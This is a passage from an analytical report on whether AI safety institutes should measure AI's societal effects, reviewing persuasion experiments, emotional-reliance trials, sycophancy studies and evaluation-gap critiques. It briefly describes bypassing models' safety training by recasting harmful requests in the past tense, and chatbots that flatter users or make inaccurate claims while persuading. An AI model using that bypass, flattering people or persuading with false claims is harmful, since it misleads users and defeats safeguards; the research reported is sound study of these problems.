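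Control includes two topics that go beyond any single model. *AI ecosystem monitoring* extends the monitoring of an AI system to its wider environment. *Societal resilience research* aims to strengthen economic, security and other infrastructure so that society can adapt to the changes AI brings. AISI has a team of the same name but puts more emphasis on finding out what is going wrong.

The area of risk assessment comes even closer to a monitor's work. Song and colleagues call the assessment and forecasting of societal impacts "one of the most central goals" of the field. They want field tests of AI's effects on things such as labor, inequality, market concentration, polarization, mental health and education. They also want researchers to study how AI interacts with social, economic and political structures, because tests of individual systems might miss risks that arise from these interactions.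 Their account of losing control of AI includes people *passively* ceding it, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment than the deceptive, self-copying models in the British founding paper are.

Song and colleagues also explain why such measurements often go wrong. A measure lacks *construct validity* if it doesn't capture the concept it is meant to, which is why the benefits office's override rate would fail as a measure of influence. Song and colleagues warn that insurance methods work well for harms that are easy to price, but can miss risks that arise from several causes together or from systemic factors that are hard to quantify.

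The consensus is not binding, and contributors took part as individuals, so none of their institutes has to follow it. Song and colleagues also limited it to technical research, excluding research on AI policy. Still, its breadth helps the case for a wider remit. It shows that a large group of technical specialists, some of them from the institutes, already regard societal effects as part of AI safety, which makes it harder to claim that the subject belongs entirely to others.

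### What the network is for

The institutes' joint work has focused on technical questions instead of societal effects. When ten members launched their international network in November 2024, they described the institutes as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator.

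According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the purpose is now to build shared scientific understanding and internationally recognized ways of "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". This means measuring AI models, not social effects such as loneliness or lost skills.

The network's recent work fits that description. At San Diego, members discussed automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. They followed up in July 2026 with guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). A test result from Seoul is more useful in Ottawa if both institutes test in the same way. Likewise, ten governments asking the same survey question about chatbots would learn far more than one government asking it alone. The network is a natural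 place to agree on such a question, but its current purpose gives members no reason to propose one.

### Definitions, laws and hosts

The four institutes' outputs are more alike than their remits.

| | Basis | Societal wording | One output | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Government announcement and funding agreements | Disinformation and election interference | Alignment research funded with AISI | Funded research on AI systems |
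| Japan | Unit within a public agency | Definition of safety includes risks to society | Evaluation guide, updated in 2026 | Societal wording turned into advice for testers |
| South Korea | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Impact assessment and social science research | Test of data leaks by AI agents | Funded research on AI systems |
| Singapore | Designation by IMDA | Emotional dependency and cognitive offloading | Red teaming challenge on cultural bias | Funded research on AI systems |

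None of these outputs is a repeated measurement of people or institutions.

A broad definition of safety doesn't seem to create a mandate to monitor AI's effects on society. Japan's definition describes for developers what a safe system should be like, so the natural way to apply it is to examine more properties of the system. It doesn't assign anyone to find out whether the risks to society are actually falling, so somebody would have to decide that the institute should do this before it began studying the public.

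The South Korean law may even have reduced the pressure on the institute to study society. The Assembly put social change in the national plan and statistics in a separate article, which gave officials good reason to think that these were other people's jobs. The law protects only the duties it contains, but a monitoring duty in Article 12 would be fairly durable, because a South Korean minister can't rewrite the article in a speech, as Kyle could with AISI's priorities.

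Singapore has the most explicit societal program without a dedicated law. One possible reason is its host, IMDA, which is responsible for an inclusive digital society as well as a digital economy. The institute itself is at a university, whereas Japan's and South Korea's are in bodies devoted to technology. Canada's is in a department concerned with industry, although its research money is distributed through organizations that could fund social scientists. Four cases are too few to confirm this explanation, and the oldest of these institutes opened only in 2024. A serious study of whether AI erodes people's skills could easily take longer than the institutes have existed, and Singapore's researchers may be in the middle of one.

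## What large human studies of persuasion and reliance can show about society

AISI has published large experiments on people, which are hard to find among the work of the institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its researchers have measured how far a chatbot can shift someone's political opinions, and how attached people become to one after a month. Supporters of a wider remit can reasonably cite this work, since it cannot be done on a cyber range. But the experiments measure the effects of conversations that researchers arranged. To learn anything about a country from them, one also has to know how many such conversations take place, who is behind them and what else people hear.

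### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), a team from AISI and several universities, recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They published the results in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, in most cases chatted with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for that position, and then rated it again. The study covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

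Each model's effect is the difference in average final ratings between the people it tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised average agreement by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok-3 by 9.1 and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. These points measure agreement with a position rather than votes. A 10-point effect could mean that everybody agreed a little more, or that a few people changed their minds completely.

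The *Science* study had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether a person would have done just as well. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised), the researchers looked for the strongest human persuaders they could find. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

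The researchers didn't tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
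| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but any improvement in their results was small enough to be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

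The last experiment measured behavior by having an AI and 18 canvassers compete to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7 pence.

These conversations were all typed and between strangers, which favors AI because it can write instantly. Canvassers lose most of their skills when they can't speak to people or meet them in person. The researchers acknowledge that people may do better face to face, or with an audience that already trusts them. So AI can beat skilled people at persuasion by text, but nobody yet knows whether it can do so in other settings.

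### What makes a model persuasive, and whether it tells the truth

In the *Science* study, tailoring the AI's message to each person, which many people worry about, added less than half a point to its persuasiveness on average. Model size mattered more, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different *post-training*, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves.

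The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each step, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. An institute that monitored only the leading companies' models could therefore miss some of the most persuasive chatbots.

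The best instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out the listener's views first did worse than the simple instruction. In the later study, people's views likewise shifted further when a persuader made more checkable claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

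The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Science* experiments, and compared its verdicts on a sample with those of two professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average.

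The false claims look more like a side effect of saying so much than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is only mildly comforting, because listeners don't seem to notice the false claims. In the study with the debaters, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

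The AI Security Institute's evidence on ordinary use is less alarming. In a separate experiment, some people researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the web. Both groups came to believe more true things and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The institute cautions that other studies have found otherwise. The comparison with web search matters as much as the result, because a chatbot that leaves people better informed may still be no improvement on the search engine they would have used instead.

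### How long the effects last

A month after the first *Science* experiment, the researchers contacted some of the participants again and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation.

The persuasive effects had mostly faded after ten months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the contests with debaters, canvassers and others, most of them ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

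The two follow-ups involved different models and different people, so their results can't be combined to show how the effect changes over time. Still, any figure for persistence needs to come with the time since the conversation. A brief effect may be enough for a campaign that reaches someone the night before an election, but a campaign to change a country's views on immigration needs its effect to last for years. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

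### A month of talking to an AI

AISI's researchers did study repeated conversations when they looked at emotional reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the UK chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, confided in users, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in becoming closer. They randomly assigned each person to one version, and to either personal topics or British policy debates. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

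People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. The difference in attachment grew, however. Users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster over the month. They also reported wanting AI companionship more in future. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation.

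Warm versions of the AI improved people's mood right after a conversation, but over the month they had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to miss the AI more while liking it less. This estimate can help a developer decide how warm to make a chatbot, but it can't show how chatbots in general affect people, because everyone in the trial talked to one. The trial also lasted only a month and studied the general population, so it might have missed serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

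The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites a survey in which 33% of respondents had used AI for emotional support or company. The Kirk paper shows that this survey was the trial's entry questionnaire. Most of those who had used AI this way had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not companion products. The respondents matched the census, but they were also willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month. People who strongly dislike chatbots had a good reason not to sign up, so the true figure may well be lower than 33%. The AI Security Institute's own summary wrongly rounds the 33% up to "over a third".

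### Flattery, measured in models and in people

AISI's study of *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, had no human participants. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 440 prompts about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and gave them to three models. Some prompts asked a question, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. Others expressed the same idea as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. Two AI models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

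Replies to questions were hardly sycophantic. Replies to other prompts scored about 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose as users became more certain. Having a model turn the user's claim into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Anyone can easily do this, and AISI publicized the work in April 2026. However, the two graders were also among the three models tested, and one consistently gave higher scores than the other.

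*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. This part of the study was model evaluation on a social topic, like AISI's earlier work on career advice for invented teenagers. Measuring how flattery affects people requires exposing people to it, so the researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Even one interaction with a sycophantic AI weakened participants' intentions to act for the good of others.

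Neither study measures how often people discuss their firm convictions with a chatbot instead of asking it questions, which a monitor would want to know.

### From a conversation to a country

A 10-point effect in a persuasion study can mean a much smaller change in public opinion. Suppose, in an invented election, that a persuasive conversation with AI moves people by 10 points and that 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. Suppose also that 5% of voters have such a conversation, and that 70% of the conversations favor one side while 30% favor the other. Across all voters, support would then shift by 0.08 points toward the side that most of the conversations favored.

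Out of every 1,000 voters, 50 talk to a persuasive AI. On polling day, 35 of them are 4 points closer to the first side and 15 are 4 points closer to the second. The 15 cancel out 15 of the 35, which leaves 20 people who have moved by 4 points each, or 80 points altogether. Spread across 1,000 voters, that comes to 0.08 points:

10 × 0.40 × 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.08

So under these assumptions, a large effect on individuals produces a very small effect on the electorate. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time. Some of the alternative assumptions come from the studies above, and others are invented.

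| Assumption | Starting value | Lower and higher values | Net shift in points | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 10 points | 8.6 and 15.9 points | 0.07 and 0.13 | Randomized experiments |
| Share that persists | 40% | 14% and 100% | 0.03 and 0.20 | Repeat surveys of the same people at several intervals |
| Voters reached | 5% | 1% and 13% | 0.02 and 0.21 | Repeated surveys of the public, and usage records |
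| Split between sides | 70 to 30 | 50 to 50 and 100 to 0 | 0 and 0.20 | Records of which positions chatbots argue for, and to whom |

The lower value for the immediate effect comes from the older GPT-4o, and the higher one from the most persuasive combinations in the *Science* study. Using the higher value instead of the lower one doesn't quite double the net shift. Exposure makes far more difference. The 13% comes from an AISI survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters and is roughly the share of the eligible electorate that used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. These voters were looking for information, and nothing suggests that anyone had told their chatbots to campaign, so 13% is probably far too high an estimate of the share who had persuasive conversations that year. But if half of all voters someday talked to a persuasive AI, the net shift would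 be 0.8 points.

The split between the sides is the only one of the four factors that can cancel or reverse the effect. Experiments can't measure this split, because the researchers decide what each chatbot argues for. A monitor would have to find out what campaigns, foreign governments and ordinary chatbots are telling people.

Other campaign messages complicate the calculation further. A voter who spends ten minutes with a party's chatbot might otherwise have spent them with its canvasser. If the canvasser would have moved her 7 points in the same direction, the AI has added only 3, and the net shift in the example falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. She might also hear from both sides' chatbots, which could leave her views unchanged or put her off politics. AISI could test that by having two chatbots argue with the same person. To learn how often voters hear from both sides, someone would have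 to ask a sample of them to record what they see and hear during a campaign.

People may also adapt, for example by learning to discount the many facts an AI gives them, much as they learned to ignore banner ads. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the evidence for this is weak so far, since telling people that AI wrote a message hasn't made it less persuasive. Campaigns and developers will adapt too.

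AISI could measure how the public adapts to chatbots by repeating one of its own experiments every year with new participants and the same chatbot. The four-week trial used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, so the researchers could keep a copy and run it unchanged in 2030. If it persuaded people less each year, the change would be in the people, because the model would be the same. The researchers would need to ask about issues that stay relevant over the years, which are hard to find.

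### What the average leaves out

The net shift of 0.08 points is an average across the whole electorate, and the shift could be larger in some places. If all the conversations in the example took place in a tenth of the constituencies, half the voters there would have had one, and opinion there would move by 0.8 points. That could matter in a close race, if opinions on an issue translate into votes.

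The average also doesn't show who controls the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that even if both sides have equal access to the best AI, power may move to the companies that supply it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. In the example, a 50–50 split produces no net shift, so a monitor that measured only public opinion would find no change, even though both parties now depended on the same supplier to reach voters. For anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, that dependence may matter more than the net shift in opinion.

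Effects on reliance don't cancel out the way opposing political persuasion can. If one chatbot moves a voter to the left and another moves her neighbor to the right, overall opinion stays the same, but if both neighbors become dependent on chatbots, both add to the number of dependent people. A small individual effect can therefore become a large social one if enough people are exposed. Applied to a million people, the figure of one in 23 would mean about 43,000 additional people who missed their AI more while liking it less. That estimate compares a country where people use warm chatbots with one where they use cold chatbots, not with a country that has no chatbots.

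Whether reliance is harmful still depends on what the chatbot replaces. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes another survey of UK adults, led by Florence Enock. She calls for research on when these conversations complement people's existing support and when they might replace human relationships. To find out, a monitor would have to follow the same people for years and ask about their friendships as well as their chatbot use.

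### Potential effects and actual ones

A skeptic could accept all these results but object that they concern what AI could do, not what it is doing. The researchers themselves supply much of the evidence for this objection. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with AI unpaid. When AISI introduced its Societal Resilience team in 2025, it conceded that reliable data were lacking on how people use advanced AI in different sectors and what effects this has.

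The objection is largely right about persuasion at present. Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, so some people have been exposed. But these experiments can't show whether exposure is closer to one voter in a thousand or one in ten, which in the invented election is the difference between 0.002 points and 0.16. Better estimates of the immediate effect won't help much until someone has measured exposure.

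The objection is weaker for reliance, because people are already using AI in roughly the way the trial tested. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how much they seek a relationship with the user, and found that scores were rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. On the trial's scale, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3, and attachment was strongest at about 0.5. The experiment can guide social measurement because it shows how people respond to each level of warmth, while the model scores show what level they are getting. If AISI scored new models every year and asked the public how often they used them for company, it could estimate whether attachment to AI was likely to be growing, and then check the estimate against what people reported.

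Surveys can't replace the experiments either. They give weak evidence about causes, and some effects are too small for them to detect. Suppose that ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale. To have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.08 points, a pollster would have to question about 1.5 million people before the election and another 1.5 million after it. No institute will run a survey that large, but it could get a rough figure far more cheaply by multiplying an experimental effect by a measured exposure, as long as it also published its assumptions.

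The experiments are therefore a reasonable starting point for measuring society, and AISI has already done the part that takes the most skill, which is designing persuasive chatbots. The next part is more routine. It could begin with a yearly survey that asks a few thousand people, in the same words each time, whether a chatbot has recently tried to change their mind and on what subject. The survey would miss people who didn't notice such an attempt. This is a serious gap, because participants in AISI's studies rarely noticed false claims, so the institute would also need records of conversations.

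## Whether skill in testing models carries over to measuring society

Even a routine yearly survey takes skill to run, because researchers who draw a poor sample can report a trend that never happened. People who test AI models mostly have other skills, but one of the main arguments for giving them the job is that they understand AI.

### A missing premise

The argument is that evaluators, the people who test models, should measure AI's effects on society because they know what AI can do, and nobody can measure those effects without knowing that. The AI Security Institute gives a similar reason for studying the societal effects most closely tied to progress in AI, saying that it works on both model tests and real-world risks.

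Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Measuring how cars affect a city's air requires some knowledge of exhaust, which mechanics have. Cities still don't put mechanics in charge of air monitoring, because a chemist can look up what exhaust contains in an afternoon, while a mechanic would need years to learn atmospheric chemistry. The argument about AI works only if knowledge of AI is the part of the job that is hardest to get from someone else.

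Evaluators know some things that few other people do. A statistician can read that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company in all 12 runs, but she can't see the confidential parts of AISI's methods, and she probably can't try an unreleased model herself. She may also struggle to judge whether a model failed because the task was too hard for it or because the tester gave it poor tools. But she could measure AI's effects on society if she could easily ask evaluators questions.

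### The evaluation gap

Evaluators also know less about what AI can do than the argument assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. AISI staff served on the report's secretariat, so the criticism comes from people close to the institutes.

They give three reasons for the gap. First, many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Second, test scores don't reliably predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as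 more reliable models. Third, nobody can test in advance for everything users will do. For example, researchers have got around models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI website, experts and governments increasingly agree that the gap exists and needs closing promptly. That is a good reason to study models after release, but a weaker reason to monitor society. A hospital could close the gap for itself by recording every mistake its chatbot made with real patients, and still not know whether its junior doctors were learning less.

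Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers have information about their models that outsiders lack, including what went into the training data, what safety problems came up and how the models did on internal tests. If knowing the most about AI qualified someone to measure its effects on society, the best candidates would be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a conclusion few people who want public monitoring would accept.

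### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) propose dividing evaluation into three layers: *capability*, *human interaction* and *systemic impact*. Each successive layer covers more of the circumstances that determine whether a model does harm.

The main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, testers check how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who is reading and whether the app labels AI content clearly. At the systemic layer, they study whether public knowledge or trust in the media suffers, which depends partly on whether the country has fact-checkers and news sources that people believe. Work can proceed at all three layers at once. The suggested methods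 for the systemic layer are pilot studies and staged releases, impact assessments after the fact, and forecasts or simulations.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023, and found very few at the second and third layers. This was unsurprising, because the public had been using ChatGPT for less than a year and systemic effects had had little time to appear.

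They then suggested that developers should have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and that companies that build applications would be well placed to study how people use them. Governments and other outside bodies would often be in the best position to assess systemic impacts. This leaves the slowest layer to somebody other than their own employer, but their reasons are good. Governments can use public data and are already responsible for long-term safety. Outside bodies also have specialist knowledge, and the paper's examples are finance, the environment and public health. That supports giving this work to a health ministry or a financial regulator at least as much as to an AI safety institute.

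Researchers have since developed more methods for the third layer, including a framework for assessing whole countries and a way to track the tools that AI agents use. But in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still called research on metrics for capabilities and real-world impacts "immature and fragmented".

### How the two kinds of work differ

Testing a model and measuring a society differ in almost every practical respect.

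| | Testing a model | Measuring a society |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | A model, with or without tools | People, offices, firms or markets |
| Sampling | Testers write or choose the tasks | Researchers draw names from a list, and some people refuse |
| Control group | An older model, or the same model without a tool | Places that don't yet use AI, which may differ in other ways |
| Time span | Hours to weeks | Years |
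| Validity | Does the task represent the ability? | Does the indicator represent the change, and did AI cause it? |
| Repeatability | Testers can run the model again while they have access | Nobody can run last year again |

Testing models is much easier because the tests can be repeated. For most results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI ran each task ten times on each model. It has since released a free tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. But a survey researcher who finds that last year's sample was too small can't go back and ask more people how lonely they were then.

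Sampling causes less obvious trouble. Suppose an institute wants to know what share of government clerks read AI drafts carefully, and it checks 2,000 of them. (The figures are invented.) If it picked each clerk independently from the whole country, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. It would be cheaper to visit 40 offices and check 50 clerks in each. But clerks in the same office share a manager and a workload, so they tend to behave alike, and the fiftieth clerk adds little to what the first 49 revealed. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, which is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,000 clerks provide as much information as about 339 independent ones:

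2,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 339

The margin of error is then 5.3 points. An institute that overlooked this could announce a four-point difference between one year and the next as a real change when chance could easily explain it.

Model testers meet a version of this problem. The error bars in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* treat each task as an independent observation, but if several tasks depend on the same trick, a model that can do the trick will pass them all. A good evaluator could probably learn about clustered samples quickly, though she might not realize she needed to.

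Validity is hard to establish in both kinds of work. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon", which is not a harmful stereotype. Someone who has seen a test fail like that should question whether an indicator such as the override rate in a benefits office measures what it is meant to.

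### What evaluators would bring

Evaluators are good at *elicitation*, or getting a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute found that in late 2024, the best software for helping models use tools and split up their work raised success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. A social scientist who tested a model without such software would have underestimated what a firm could do with it. Evaluators also know the kinds of mistakes current models make, so they could plant realistic errors in a benefits office's drafts.

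They can also design experiments, and not only on persuasion. In a study by the AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols, some with help from AI and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI. A comparison of clerks with AI drafts and clerks without them would use much the same design, although it would have to last longer and the clerks would have other work to do.

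The most valuable skill may be forecasting what will soon be possible, because a baseline has to be collected before AI changes what is being measured. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. If that continued, the length would grow eightfold or more in two years, about the time it can take to plan a large survey and publish its results. Evaluators can also notice new uses early. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, reports that an unofficial connector for letting AI agents use Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool the following April, and OpenAI added one in August. Several months is enough time to ask a few thousand people how they do a task before AI starts doing it for them.

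### What they would have to learn

An evaluator's training has gaps in survey sampling and in the use of *administrative data*, the records that governments keep for purposes other than research, such as tax, benefits and hospital records. Researchers need legal permission to see these records and ways to link them without identifying anyone. They also need to know when rules or procedures changed, because a fall in benefit appeals, for example, may only reflect a redesigned appeal form.

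Evaluators would also need to work out causes without an experiment. Suppose successful appeals fall from 8% of decisions to 5% in offices that adopt AI, and from 8% to 6% in offices that don't. Two of the three points of improvement in the AI offices probably have some other cause. The remaining point is a fair estimate of AI's effect only if both groups of offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the best-run offices adopted AI first, they might have improved faster anyway. Model testers rarely face this problem because they decide which version of a test each model gets.

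Fieldwork is even less like running tests on a cyber range. A researcher who spends three weeks in the office might notice that clerks read carefully in the morning but rush to approve whatever is left just before five. She would need the clerks to trust her enough to behave normally while she watched, and computing power would not help her earn that trust.

Statistical offices and universities use these skills every day, which counts against the premise that knowledge of AI would be the hardest thing for a monitor to get. The premise is more convincing for tasks that depend on the details of current models, such as planting realistic errors or predicting which kinds of work will change next.

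### Assessing a whole country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how well a country could withstand the risks of advanced AI. It adapts methods that governments already use to prepare for natural disasters and infrastructure failures. One of its four authors works at AISI but wrote in a personal capacity.

The framework has three components. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that leave a country exposed, such as poverty, weak hospitals or heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* is what the country can use immediately after a shock, including emergency services, medical stockpiles and teams that respond to cyberattacks. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

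To assess a country, someone would choose a risk and then pick measurable indicators for each component. The data could come from statistics, outside experts or questionnaires that local officials fill in. The result could be a score or a label such as "high readiness". A developer could use it to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in that country, and a government could use it to find weak points.

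Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, without attempting an overall score. Some of the indicators conflict. Australia ranks fifth on one global index of healthcare capacity, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. It is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government entities met the required security practices in 2024. About 31% of its businesses with ten or more employees reported cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Australian firms may suffer more attacks, or they may be better at noticing them.

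Other indicators are rather improvised. The number of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, serves as a proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals, although it must include many people who have never worked in security. In another entry, "CLAUDE", presumably the chatbot, grades an Australian emergency plan B- against a NATO standard.

The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It had no ideal level of resilience and no comparable results from other countries, so it couldn't establish whether Australia was resilient enough. The framework gives only a snapshot, and nobody has settled how to weight its indicators. Nor has anyone done the most important test, which is to check whether countries that do well on the framework suffer less harm when something goes wrong. The paper suggests extending the framework to overreliance, emotional dependence and the loss of skills,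 but doesn't yet have indicators for these.

Even a finished version would measure how prepared a country is rather than what AI has done to it. The trial is still useful evidence about the skills this kind of measurement needs. Knowledge of AI helped in choosing which risks to consider. After that, almost all the difficulties were old data, missing baselines and doubtful proxies, which would be familiar to a specialist in national statistics.

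### Trading agents

Financial trading is a good test of the argument because the danger involves both models and markets. Suppose many investors let AI agents trade for them, and most of the agents run on the same model. Bad news might then make those agents all sell at once.

An evaluator could study much of this without anyone's financial data. She could build a simulated market, give the agents bad news and count how many sell. More importantly, she could check whether they sell together. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold £1 million in shares and have a 10% chance of selling everything on a bad day. If they decide independently, about 100 of them sell on each bad day, for a total of about £100 million. If they all reason in the same way from the same news, they might all sell on one bad day in ten, for a total of £1 billion, and hold their shares on the other nine. The average is the same,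 but the second market is far more dangerous. Testing one agent at a time would give 10% in both cases, so the evaluator would have to run many copies side by side. She should include agents built on different companies' models, because Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share weaknesses.

An evaluator can also learn something about what agents can do outside the laboratory. For AISI's study of 177,000 publicly listed agent tools, Stein used a Claude model to sort them by what they let an agent do. Tools that let agents act, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most supported moderate-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. AISI tried the method with the UK's financial authorities.

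The download figures have serious limits, which Stein acknowledges. They cover only about a fifth of the servers that provide the tools. They record installations, so a tool installed once and forgotten counts the same as one that trades all day. They also leave out private copies, and a large bank may well build its own tools without listing them publicly. Stein thinks the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The ratings of how much is at stake come from a survey that asks American workers how much their decisions affect other people. Each tool takes the rating of the occupation it supports, so a trading tool gets the same rating whether it moves £10 or £10 million.

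Applying the simulation to a real market requires knowing how many agents there are, how much money they control, how much of it is borrowed and which model each one uses. The example assumes 1,000 agents that control £1 million each and all think alike. Trading firms have this information about themselves, and a financial regulator is the obvious body to collect it from all of them. Even full records of trades would help only if they showed which orders came from AI agents. Stein notes that some regulators already track how much critical firms depend on a few language models, and proposes that they also track agents' tools.

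So neither body could do the job alone. A regulator might not think to ask which model an agent runs on unless an evaluator helped, and the evaluator would need the regulator's data to tell whether an oddity was a serious problem. As recently as March 2026, Stein considered such structural risks mostly theoretical.

### Hiring the missing skills

An institute could hire people who have the skills it lacks. AISI has done this to some extent, with good results. It has also drawn on the expertise of university researchers, who share the credit for several of its studies. Its experiments on persuasion and emotional reliance are evidence that a model-testing body can do serious social science.

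But AISI's best social research has been experimental, the kind closest to testing models. It is weaker on surveys, as shown by the problem with how it recruited respondents for its figure on emotional support. The societal chapter of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* used no tax, benefits or health records, and no studies that followed the same people for years.

Hiring more researchers could fix the surveys fairly quickly. It would help less with the records, because even a leading labor economist at AISI would need the tax authority's permission to see pay data.

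## Who should track effects on jobs

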